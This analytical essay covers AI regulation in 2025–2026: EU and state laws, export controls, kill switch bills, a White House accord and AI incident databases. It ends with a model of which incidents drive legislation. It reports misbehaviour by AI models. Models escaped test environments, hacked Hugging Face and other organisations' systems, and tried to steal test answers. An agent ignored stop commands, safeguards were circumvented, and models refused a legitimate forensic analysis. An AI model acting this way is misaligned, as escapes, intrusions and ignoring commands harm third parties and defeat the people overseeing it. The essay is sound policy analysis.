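The European Union was already negotiating its AI Act when ChatGPT launched. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their use, such as hiring or policing, and a model that can write anything from a poem to a job reference fits badly into such a list. Member governments had noticed the gap by then, and the common position they adopted six days after the launch had a section on general-purpose AI but left the details for later. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for specific duties on the developers of such models. France, Germany and Italy resisted that autumn and wanted companies to follow codes of conduct instead.

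The December 2023 compromise on the EU's AI Act set two levels of duties. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Both sets of duties have applied since August 2025.

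ChatGPT changed a binding law on frontier models within about a year, although some weaker provision was probably coming anyway. The launch fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event poorly because it was a product release rather than a harmful event, and it worked more like one of Kingdon's symbols.

California passed a law on frontier models in September 2025, and New York followed in December. Both laws require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. Supporters based their case mainly on what future models might do. In 2023, President Biden ordered developers to share safety test results with the federal government, but President Trump rescinded that order when he returned to office.

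### Mythos and the June measures

The Trump administration at first opposed AI regulation. David Sacks, then its AI adviser, accused the developer Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". He thought the leading companies wanted complicated safety rules that only they could follow. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) dates the change of approach to April 2026, when Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities. The heads of the National Security Agency and the CIA voiced grave concern about what the newest models could do, and financial regulators worried about attacks on banks.

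In early June, Trump signed an executive order requiring federal agencies to protect their networks against AI-assisted attacks and build a classified process for assessing how well frontier models can hack. Developers could choose to give the government access to a new model for 30 days before its release, and the order explicitly created no licensing requirement.

Within days the Commerce Department put Mythos and its public version, Fable, under export controls, a step that looked a lot like licensing. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The controls restricted access only for foreign nationals, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), but Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including its own employees. The department lifted the controls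 about two weeks later, after Anthropic had strengthened Fable's safeguards and agreed to help develop a common scale for the severity of such workarounds. Around the same time, OpenAI held back the general release of its GPT-5.6 Sol model at the government's request. The model became widely available on 9 July.

The alarm in these months was about what the models could do rather than damage they had done. Officials seem to have learned of the flaw in Fable before most of the public, so they had the head start that Birkland's conditions rule out. They could use that head start because the Commerce Department already had power over exports. Export controls were a poor fit for the problem, though, because a rule about foreigners ended up cutting off Americans. Klonick (2026) reports in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argued export controls were already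 working as an unofficial kill switch for frontier models, with serious due-process problems.

The administration denied that it was running an unofficial licensing system. By mid-July it was considering a self-regulatory body for frontier developers, modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had suggested a similar body, which companies would join voluntarily until its safety assessments had proved reliable, when membership would become compulsory. The nuclear industry set a precedent by founding its own inspection institute after Three Mile Island.

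### The Hugging Face breach

On 16 July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July, OpenAI admitted that two of its models were responsible. The models had escaped from an internal test environment and were trying to steal the answers to the test.

The breach meets Birkland's conditions fairly well. It was sudden and, at the time, highly unusual, and most officials learned of it when the public did. It did limited harm, but it suggested that more capable models could do much worse. Its main political weakness was that the victim was a technology company, so there was no grieving parent to testify. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called it "quite mind-blowing" that the models had done all this autonomously.

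Some AI security experts had said that governments would act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI", and Kahn and Forlini ask whether the breach was that event. The comparison gives less reason to expect legislation than the experts probably intended, because Congress passed no major statute after Three Mile Island.

People drew conflicting lessons from the breach. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, called for mandatory safety testing and disclosure of security incidents. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, a campaign group, wanted an international ban on developing superintelligent AI. Delangue argued for models with fewer restrictions. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, leading American models refused to help because the requests looked like hacking, so it used a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University concluded that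 American policy should support competitive open models. Robert Trager of Oxford University expected governments to restrict open models, and said that doing so would oblige them to defend their citizens.

This is the widening of debate that Birkland describes. It means a law "about the breach" could have tightened or loosened access to powerful models.

### Two bills in two days

The first bills arrived on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) announced the AI Kill Switch Act, which Lieu, a California Democrat, had written with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Its main provisions are these:

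- Developers of the most powerful systems must be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. A company that lacks this ability could pay up to $2 million a day.
- The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. Ignoring such an order could cost up to $20 million a day.
- Companies must report safety incidents to the government.

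According to Klonick, the bill covers companies with at least $500 million in AI revenue and models that cost at least $100 million in computing to train. The federal cybersecurity agency would decide the details of which companies, models and incidents are covered.

A second bill appeared on the same day. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, with five original cosponsors, including Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Larger developers would face heavier duties, such as independent audits, plans for managing catastrophic risk and prompt reports of serious incidents. The sponsors also wanted uniform national standards in place of a patchwork of state laws.

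Two days is very little time to draft either bill and find support in the other party, so most of the text was probably ready before OpenAI's disclosure, and perhaps before Hugging Face's. Members of Congress had also been discussing a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, since at least June. The Washington Examiner covered it in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The breach gave these policy entrepreneurs a good moment to publish.

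### A stalled Congress and a voluntary accord

Neither bill moved far that summer. On 17 September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. In the Senate, Bernie Sanders of Vermont wanted to ban superintelligence, Josh Hawley of Missouri had a safety bill, and John Kennedy of Louisiana was about to introduce a kill switch bill. Stanciuc (2026) found no timetable for a vote on any of these proposals in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

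Kennedy's proposal left the switch with the companies rather than the government. Kennedy planned to seek unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and considered this the only feasible idea in the near term. Kennedy said passing a fuller AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterm elections and probably also in the weeks after them. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, called the window before the elections "essentially shut". Congress also faced a president who still opposed regulation, as Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) noted.

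Alarm was growing outside Congress. In September, an AI researcher resigned and people in the industry issued a series of warnings. By then, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta had also disclosed a testing incident.

The White House responded with a two-page accord, signed on 29 September by Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers: companies should monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and make an independent board committee responsible for the whole arrangement.

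One passage of the accord commits companies to ensuring that their models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways. Mascellino connects it with the disclosures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, which probably explain such specific wording. The signatories also accepted that laws might eventually make sense, but the accord created no legal duties. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves, and that the vice president also preferred working with the companies to regulating them. The executive order that Trump signed that day dealt with terminology, replacing the term "artificial intelligence" in government usage, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026).

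A task force, the Super Intelligence Force, followed on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its other leaders come from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The Force adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October, with a deadline of mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force commissioned a study of AI risks and planned a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches and hacks. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

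In December, after a meeting with the Force, the six companies added some detail to the accord. They agreed to form internal monitoring teams, hire external auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January 2027 and to aim for a first board review by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

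Voluntary promises of this kind are weak, but the Federal Trade Commission can sometimes treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of the Force's leaders. The promises could also weaken the case for a statute, because opponents of an AI bill can now point to auditors. The regulator's reforms after Three Mile Island may have weakened the case for a statute in the same way.

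### The elections and the December bills

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections and take control in January 2027. Sanders said afterwards that AI had become "a major campaign issue all over the country", as quoted in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). He has campaigned hard for AI regulation, which gave him reason to think so.

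Stronger bills appeared within weeks. On 19 November, Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. A discussion draft followed in early December, along with the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff of California and a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a regulator for advanced AI within the Commerce Department, but the bills differ in how much power they would give it.

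- Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet federal safety standards. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require a minimum of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.
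- The MONITOR Act would require federal approval before the release of an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing.
- The revised FRONTIER Act also relies on independent organisations, and has no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act is the strongest proposal as written, but most of its provisions would start only 18 months after it became law, although the power to issue emergency orders would start almost at once. Given how much changed between April and December 2026, an 18-month delay could leave the rules badly out of date.

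None of the three would override stronger state laws. That is a large change from July, when national uniformity was one of the FRONTIER Act's main purposes. The change may also have reduced support for the bill, since Obernolte, its original Republican sponsor, had not signed up to the new version by early December. The long dispute over preemption in the oil spill law ended in the states' favour. The dispute over AI may end the same way, but this kind of change is much easier to make in a draft than in a final vote.

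On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement to keep humans in control of AI, which Britain would pursue as president of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The "Manchester Compact" would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Burnham justified it mainly by the possibility that AI will soon improve itself without human direction, rather than by an incident that had already occurred. Disclosure is probably the easiest part to agree on, as it was after Chernobyl.

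| Measure | Date | Type | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Agreed December 2023 | Enacted statute | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| California and New York laws on frontier models | 2025 | Enacted state statutes | Older than the 2026 alarms |
| Order on cyber defence and model testing | June 2026 | Executive action | Testing is voluntary for companies |
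| Export controls on Mythos and Fable | June 2026 | Executive action | Lifted after about two weeks |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July 2026 | House bill | Not enacted |
| FRONTIER Act | 23 July 2026, later revised | House bill | Not enacted |
| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | Voluntary agreement | First deadlines on 31 December |
| Super Intelligence Force | 4 October 2026 | Executive body | At work; has issued no binding rules |
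| SAFE AI Act | Outline on 19 November 2026 | Discussion draft | Not formally introduced |
| MONITOR Act | Early December 2026 | Senate bill | Not enacted |
| Manchester Compact | 30 November 2026 | Diplomatic proposal | For negotiation in 2027 |

A bill that has not passed by the end of a Congress expires. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce their bills.

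### Whether several alarms add up

The day after OpenAI's disclosure, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told Kahn and Forlini that the Hugging Face breach might not lead to regulation by itself. But he thought that Mythos had already alarmed policymakers and that there were now "enough data points" to show where the technology was heading. On this view, no single event matters most, and the alarms are what Kingdon called "accompaniments" to one another.

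If alarms accumulate in this way, official responses should get stronger over time, and in Congress they did. The July kill switch bill mostly concerned stopping a system after something had gone wrong, while the SAFE AI Act would let the government test models, set standards for them and slow their development. Beyer cited "recent AI incidents", in the plural, when he announced the outline.

The administration's most forceful response was the export controls in June, which came before the breach and before most of the disclosures about escaped models. Its later measures depended on companies' cooperation, perhaps because the companies had become more cooperative and the government had less need of force. Another possibility is that Trump never wanted regulation and the June controls were an exception for a specific security flaw.

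The idea is also hard to disprove, because almost any law will follow several incidents. Birkland's suspicion about frequent events suggests the opposite effect. If escapes from test environments become routine, the tenth may get less attention than the first. Repeated polls showed that public concern hardly changed after the breach, but lawmakers and officials may still respond to a series of incidents that voters barely notice.

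### Whether OpenAI's account led lawmakers to the wrong remedy

Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University in New York, accepts that the breach was serious but objects to how OpenAI described it. The company presented its models as so capable and determined that they broke out, though it acknowledged in the same post that it had lowered their guardrails for the test. Some security experts saw the breach as an ordinary failure of containment. Dan Guido, of the security firm Trail of Bits, called it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off".

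In Deborah Stone's terms, these are two causal stories about the same event, and they support different remedies. People who blame a machine too powerful to contain would naturally favor a kill switch, while those who blame a careless company would favor imposing duties on the company. Klonick's list includes mandatory incident reporting, independent audits of testing and containment, security standards for internal tests, and liability for harm to third parties. Klonick adds that most existing and proposed rules do not cover what companies do with models internally, which is where this breach began.

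Klonick gives two reasons to worry about choosing badly. The first is that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, so a story about the power of its models also served as advertising, whether or not anyone intended it. The second is that regulation is hard to undo once companies and officials have adapted to it. Klonick's example is website cookie notices, which persist although they achieve little.

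A practical problem with kill switches supports this argument. A switch is useful only if someone knows when to use it, and OpenAI's models carried out tens of thousands of automated actions before anyone noticed the intrusion. Better monitoring would have helped sooner than a kill switch.

Both stories can be true, however. By Klonick's own account, the models found a previously unknown flaw in another company's software while looking for answers to their test. A less capable model in an equally careless laboratory would probably have stayed inside the test environment. The breach required both a capable model and a badly secured test, and a sensible law could address both.

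Lawmakers' later choices also do not suggest that OpenAI misled them for long. The Kill Switch Act already included incident reporting, and the FRONTIER Act, which appeared the same day, included independent audits. By December the SAFE AI Act covered testing before internal use and liability to third parties, both of which Klonick had asked for or implied. The White House accord included outside auditors, though without legal force. Klonick's worry fits Kennedy's bill best, since Kennedy thought a switch controlled by the companies was the only measure that could pass, and passing a weak remedy because it is easy could use up the only chance to legislate.

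The December bills also contain provisions that Klonick would probably attribute to hype, such as limits on the speed of development. These provisions are based on fear of self-improving AI, a danger the breach did not demonstrate.

### Elections and insiders

The incidents may have mattered less than they seem. The strongest bills came four months after the breach but within about a month of the elections. The new majority and the prominence of AI in the campaign would have improved the prospects of AI bills even if OpenAI's models had stayed in their test environment. The removal of preemption from the FRONTIER Act also looks more like a response to the change in party strength than to the breach.

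Warnings from inside the industry are the other rival explanation. Schiff's September post, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff 2026), begins with the "clear message" from AI experts and executives and only later mentions developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents". Schiff had also been hearing about existential danger for years. One of the suggestions Schiff found most promising was to place independent monitors within AI companies, and that suggestion is a more likely source for the MONITOR Act than any detail of the breach.

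Warnings are difficult to separate from incidents because much of the information about both came from the companies. The public learned about Mythos's abilities from Anthropic and about which models had broken into Hugging Face from OpenAI. An executive's call for regulation is also more convincing after a competitor's model has hacked someone.

The timing of the elections is suggestive, but a detailed bill takes months to write, and the SAFE AI Act's outline came 16 days after the vote. Its sponsors, one of whom is a Republican, must therefore have started while Republicans still expected to hold at least some power. The sponsors also gave different reasons for the bill. Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules "while their own models break out of test environments" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*,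 2026). Beyer mentioned both incidents and experts' warnings. Maloy mentioned neither, and argued that companies should have to show they had done their homework.

The incidents probably influenced what the bills contain, while the elections influenced how likely they are to pass. Liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties is a provision someone would think of after the Hugging Face breach, and nobody campaigned on it. But a bill with that provision would have had little chance in a Congress whose leaders had let earlier bills wait for months.

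### The three tests

The executive measures do better than the bills on the tests of whether an event drove a rule.

Mythos probably prompted the June order, which came about two months after the model's debut and dealt with AI-assisted hacking, the threat that had alarmed officials. The administration had taken office promising to leave the industry alone, so it probably would not have set up model testing so soon without a shock. The link between the flaw in Fable and the export controls is even clearer, because the government imposed the controls in response to Amazon's findings and lifted them once Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards. But the order let developers decline testing, and the controls lasted two weeks.

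The evidence that the breach and the later disclosures led to the White House accord is weaker. The accord's wording about models that hack other systems closely matches them, and it was signed two months after OpenAI's admission. The third test is harder to meet because the administration was already considering a self-regulatory body before OpenAI came forward, so some voluntary arrangement was likely anyway. The breach probably affected the accord's timing and one of its commitments.

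No frontier-model bill can pass the tests until it becomes law, which would require Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. If one passes in 2027, its sponsors will certainly cite the Hugging Face breach, and a signature before late July 2028 would fall within Birkland's two years. People will disagree about whether such a law was coming anyway, and there will be good evidence on both sides, because bipartisan proposals existed before the breach but had made no progress. The breach would explain little about a law limited to audits and incident reports, since both were in a bill that was almost certainly in preparation before OpenAI's disclosure. Liability for escaped models, or compulsory testing before a company uses a model internally, would be much better evidence that the breach had changed the law.

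## What counts of AI incidents can and cannot forecast

Whether Congress passes a law on frontier models in 2027 will depend partly on what goes wrong before then. Several organisations keep databases of past AI incidents, and their totals have risen steeply, but these totals are a poor measure of how often AI does harm. They also contain almost no information about which incidents will change the law.

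### How the databases collect incidents

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, and human editors decide whether AI was involved closely enough for the event to count. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024 and fewer than 100 a year until 2022. It describes the records as reliable, but notes that the editors add them slowly and that they over-represent English-language news and prominent cases.

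The OECD's monitor relies on software. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how a news service groups more than 150,000 articles a day into events. Language models then sort the roughly 1,000 daily events that involve AI into incidents (which did harm), hazards (which plausibly could) and unrelated news. On 5 December 2026 the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 19,660 entries, up from about 18,935 on 10 November. It grew by about 29 entries a day, although some of these may be older events that the OECD reclassified.

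*How is AI harming us?* describes a third project, at MIT, which uses language models to sort 1,600 cases from the AI Incident Database by cause, type of harm and severity, but collects no incidents of its own.

### The latest counts by kind of harm

The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorted them into ten groups. The table's last column, which is not part of Atherton's scheme, matches each group to the nearest of the six kinds of AI incident.

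| Group | New entries | Nearest kind |
|---|---|---|
| Scams, impersonation and fraud | 27 | Abuse with synthetic media |
| Political and civic manipulation | 25 | Abuse with synthetic media |
| Errors in court filings, journalism and other formal records | 19 | Accident with a deployed system |
| Robotaxis, robots and other physical systems | 18 | Accident with a deployed system |
| Sexual images | 12 | Abuse with synthetic media |
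| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 | Mostly abuse with synthetic media |
| Chatbots and self-harm or violence | 11 | Harm to an identifiable user; some deliberate misuse |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 11 | Deliberate misuse; some loss of control |
| Policing, public services and automated decisions | 8 | Mixed |
| Jobs, pricing and profiling | 5 | Slow diffuse harm |

About half of these entries involve fakes. The longer record is similar. MIT found that malicious actors were the largest category, and its *AI Incident Tracker* classes most of the recent incidents as frauds, scams or targeted attacks, with very few cyberattacks. Booth (2026) reported in *TIME* that malicious use had grown eightfold since 2022. Loss of control is rare in all of these counts. The group in the table closest to this mixes criminals' use of AI with cases such as an agent that reportedly tried to delete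 its user's emails despite commands to stop.

Atherton warns against treating the groups as a measure of how often incidents happen. Fourteen of the 25 political entries concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, because Atherton noticed some faked election videos there and worked backwards through the local press. Some of the 148 events happened years earlier. Several developments with AI agents in late July missed the cutoff, probably including the Hugging Face breach.

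A law can also raise the count of the harm it addresses. Two of the 12 entries on sexual images are criminal cases under the Take It Down Act. Without the Act, journalists might have had no federal prosecution to report.

The clearest examples of AI harms that drove laws are sexual deepfakes and chatbot deaths, even though each of those groups has fewer than half as many entries as fraud. If every kind of incident were equally likely to lead to a law, fraud would be the most likely of these ten groups to change the law. Fraud victims are numerous and often sympathetic, but swindling people was already illegal, and the person to blame is usually an anonymous criminal rather than a company that lawmakers can regulate.

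### How definitions and news coverage change the totals

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, a July 2026 review, compares what databases and laws count as an incident. Their definitions differ most on harm that nearly happened.

| Source | What counts | Harm that did not happen |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment, with AI implicated | Included |
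| OECD monitor | Incidents and hazards, under separate labels | Included as hazards |
| AIAAIC, another public repository | A sudden event that becomes public and causes or could cause harm | Included |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights | Excluded |
| California and New York, "critical safety incident" | Certain severe events with frontier models | Included only if a model deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk |

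Legal definitions determine what companies must report. Under the EU's rules, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 for most other serious incidents. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Its clause on loss of control applies only if the model causes death or bodily injury, so it would not cover a breach like Hugging Face's. An earlier version of New York's law set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, so there might have been no incidents to count for years.

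How to count repeated failures is also unsettled, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. If one flaw in a chatbot harms 500 users, that could count as one incident, 500 incidents, or however many of the 500 cases newspapers report. Any yearly incident rate depends on the counting method.

The OECD's monitor defines hazards broadly, which raises its total. The hazards it lists for 4 and 5 December 2026 include a speech by the head of MI6 about the dangers of AI, Samsung's plan to unveil a humanoid robot, and Tesla's goal of worldwide self-driving by 2027. It also lists one fall in the price of bitcoin twice, under different headlines. The OECD acknowledges that articles published more than four days after an event are likely to appear as a separate event, so a story that stays in the news can be counted several times.

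News coverage limits all these counts. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined 480 cases from the AI Incident Database, excluding scams, misinformation and other cases outside its subject. Outsiders such as journalists, users, researchers, regulators or litigants discovered the problem in 456 of them, and the organisation's own monitoring caught only 24. Mumtaz and colleagues note that a fault that a company quietly finds and fixes will probably never appear in the database. Aviation and other hazardous industries collect reports of near misses, but no widely used system does this for AI.

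Coverage also changes over time. The OECD reports that AI incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though their number has grown. Journalists write far more about AI than they did in 2020, and far more people use it. The count can therefore rise whether the danger per user is increasing, decreasing or unchanged.

This bias distorts forecasts of regulation less than estimates of harm, because an event the public never hears about can hardly become a focusing event. A bigger problem for forecasting regulation is that a database gives an incident covered in one paragraph of a local paper the same weight as one that stays on front pages for a month. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) partly addresses this by tracking how the share of coverage changes for each of 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks.

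Compulsory reporting would give better incident rates, but it would still not record which incidents led legislators to act. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues recommend requiring companies to report a narrow set of severe events and inviting voluntary reports of the rest, because broader requirements could flood regulators with poor data.

### A projection to 2030

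Some researchers have tried to extend the counts into the future. Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025), in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, used the OECD's data from January 2018 to October 2024. The monitor had recorded about 20 incidents and hazards a month in 2018, more than 500 by late 2023 and a peak of 844 in early 2024. The researchers projected these figures to 2030 with exponential smoothing, a method that extends a series while giving the most recent values the most weight. They described three scenarios:

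- With unchecked adoption of AI, the monthly count could pass 2,500 by 2030.
- With moderate growth, it would reach about 1,000.
- With strong regulation, it would start to fall after 2025 and could end below its 2024 level.

The projection is hard to check because the OECD replaced its method in November 2024, the month after the data ended, and began to reclassify the older entries. Stanford HAI later charted the monitor's incidents without its hazards, and the highest month was January 2026, with 435. So the month that had 844 entries in the original data must have had fewer than 435 incidents in the revised data. Leaving out hazards explains some of the difference, and the new method probably explains much of the rest.

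In late 2026 the monitor was adding 29 entries a day, or about 870 a month for incidents and hazards together. That figure can't be reliably compared with the middle scenario or with the earlier peak of 844, because the old and new methods would give different totals for the same news. Without adjusting for the change in method, it is most of the way to the middle scenario's 2030 level, but barely above a peak reached nearly three years earlier.

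At most, the counts show that the decline in the third scenario has not started. The AI Incident Database, whose method has been more consistent, also suggests no decline. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) covers 101 new entries for August to October 2025, compared with the 148 for May to July 2026, though some of that increase comes from the work on Kosovo.

The scenarios also depend on assumptions about regulation that could not be tested with the data. Cebrian and colleagues' main evidence that intervention works is a fall in "jailbreak" prompts, which get around a chatbot's safeguards, after OpenAI updated ChatGPT in June 2023, but that was one company fixing its own product, not regulation. Even a perfect projection of the total number of incidents would not identify which ones, if any, would lead to a law.

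### A model of the first decisive incident

A simple model makes clear what else a forecast needs. Suppose that incidents of kind *i* happen at random, at an average rate of λᵢ a year, and that each has a conversion probability pᵢ. Focusing events of that kind then arrive at a rate of λᵢpᵢ a year. Adding up the rates for all kinds gives the total rate, Σⱼλⱼpⱼ, and three results follow:

- The chance that the first focusing event is of kind *i* is λᵢpᵢ / Σⱼλⱼpⱼ.
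- The expected wait for it is 1 / Σⱼλⱼpⱼ years.
- The chance of at least one within a year is 1 − e^(−Σⱼλⱼpⱼ).

The first result holds because, at any moment, each kind's chance of producing the next focusing event is proportional to its rate. These proportions stay the same however long the wait has been, so each kind's chance of coming first is its share of the total rate.

The numbers below are invented to show how the model works, and are not estimates.

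| Kind of incident | Incidents a year (λ) | Conversion probability (p) | Focusing events a year (λp) | Chance of being first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named victims | 20 | 0.02 | 0.400 | 47% |
| Cyberattack | 5 | 0.04 | 0.200 | 24% |
| Loss of control | 2 | 0.10 | 0.200 | 24% |
| Mass casualties | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 | 5% |
| Total | | | 0.845 | 100% |

At a rate of 0.845 a year, the expected wait for a focusing event is about 14 months, and the chance of one within a year is about 57 per cent. Mass casualties would almost certainly lead to a law, but they have only a 5 per cent chance of coming first because a milder harm usually happens sooner. A case with a named victim leads to a law only once in 50 times, but this kind is the most likely to come first because there are so many such cases.

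The results are sensitive to the conversion probabilities. Doubling the probability for loss of control from 0.10 to 0.20 would raise its chance of being first from 24 to 38 per cent, level with named victims.

The databases supply at best one of the two inputs, and the two depend on each other. If editors loosened their definition and recorded ten times as many named victims, most of the extra cases would be minor, with no prospect of changing the law. λ would rise tenfold, the average conversion probability p would fall by almost as much, and the forecast should hardly change. Combining a count from one database with a conversion probability based on a different definition could therefore make the forecast wrong by a factor of ten or more.

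Estimating p directly requires many incidents. Suppose that ten loss-of-control incidents had happened and none had led to a law. The usual statistical test would still allow a conversion probability of up to about 0.26. That range includes both 0.10 and 0.20, so ten failures could not show whether loss-of-control incidents are much less likely to lead to a law than incidents with named victims, or equally likely. Studies of shootings and natural disasters suggest that p is low for a typical event, but we cannot use them to estimate p for each kind of AI incident.

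One early case suggests that p for loss of control is above zero, at least outside the United States. In November 2026 the OECD recorded that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had announced an AI safety regulator after an OpenAI agent breached a health department website in June. The regulator would enforce standards, require rapid incident reports and impose penalties. The announcement may not lead to a statute, but if it does, one success among about ten incidents would change the estimate greatly.

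The Australian case also shows that p depends on whose laws count. If an incident had a 1 per cent chance of changing the law in each of 50 countries, and the countries decided independently, it would have a 39 per cent chance of changing the law in at least one. Countries copy each other, so the real figure would be lower, but a first law somewhere is still much more likely than a first law in Washington.

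### How far the assumptions hold

The model assumes that rates are constant, incidents are independent, and neither elections nor earlier incidents affect p. None of these assumptions is quite true. The next table changes the invented example in one way at a time.

| Change to the example | Named victims | Cyberattack | Loss of control | Mass casualties | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
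| None | 47% | 24% | 24% | 5% | 57% |
| All rates grow by 55% a year | 47% | 24% | 24% | 5% | 65% |
| Focusing events come in pairs | 47% | 24% | 24% | 5% | 34% |
| No AI law can pass in half of all years | 47% | 24% | 24% | 5% | 29% |
| p for loss of control is 0.20 | 38% | 19% | 38% | 4% | 65% |
| p for named victims is 0.002 | 8% | 41% | 41% | 9% | 38% |

The number of incidents recorded in the AI Incident Database grew by 55 per cent between 2024 and 2025. If every kind of incident grew at that rate, regulation would come sooner, but the ranking of harms most likely to drive it would stay the same. The ranking would change if some kinds grew faster than others. Doubling the rate of loss-of-control incidents has the same effect as doubling their conversion probability. A sharp rise in these incidents is plausible as companies give agents more access to email, money and code.

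The assumption that incidents are independent fails more clearly. When independent events occur at a constant rate, monthly counts typically differ from the average by about its square root. Monthly counts should therefore differ from Stanford HAI's six-month average of 326 incidents by about 18, but January 2026 was 109 above it. An upward trend explains part of that gap. Incidents also come in bunches, because one faulty model can run in millions of copies, and because one company's admission may lead others to search their own records. For a given yearly average, bunching means more quiet years and more crowded ones. If focusing events always came in pairs, the chance of seeing any within a year would fall from 57 to 34 per cent.

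A divided legislature might block AI laws for years at a time, whatever happened, but it would block some kinds more than others. This could change the order in which harms lead to regulation, whereas blocking all kinds equally would only lengthen the wait. Congress passed the Take It Down Act almost unanimously while bills on frontier models did not pass, so a change of majority could raise p much more for loss of control than for sexual deepfakes.

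Earlier incidents could raise or lower p. Kingdon's accompaniments would raise it, while the loss of effect that Birkland suspects in frequent events would lower it. An earlier law could also satisfy legislators or give them something to extend. The model cannot represent these effects because its p does not depend on earlier incidents or laws.

The last row of the table changes the question from which harm will first lead to any AI law to which will first lead to a national law on frontier models. This narrower question calls for a much lower p for named victims. With a p of 0.002, named victims drop from first place to last.

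Two smaller problems also affect the order. The model dates a focusing event by when the incident happened, but legislatures work at different speeds, as they did on deepfakes, so the first incident to prompt legislation may not produce the first law. The model also counts each incident as only one kind of harm, but the Hugging Face breach was both a cyberattack and a loss of control, so whoever labeled it would decide which kind it counted toward.

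### Rare disasters and heavy tails

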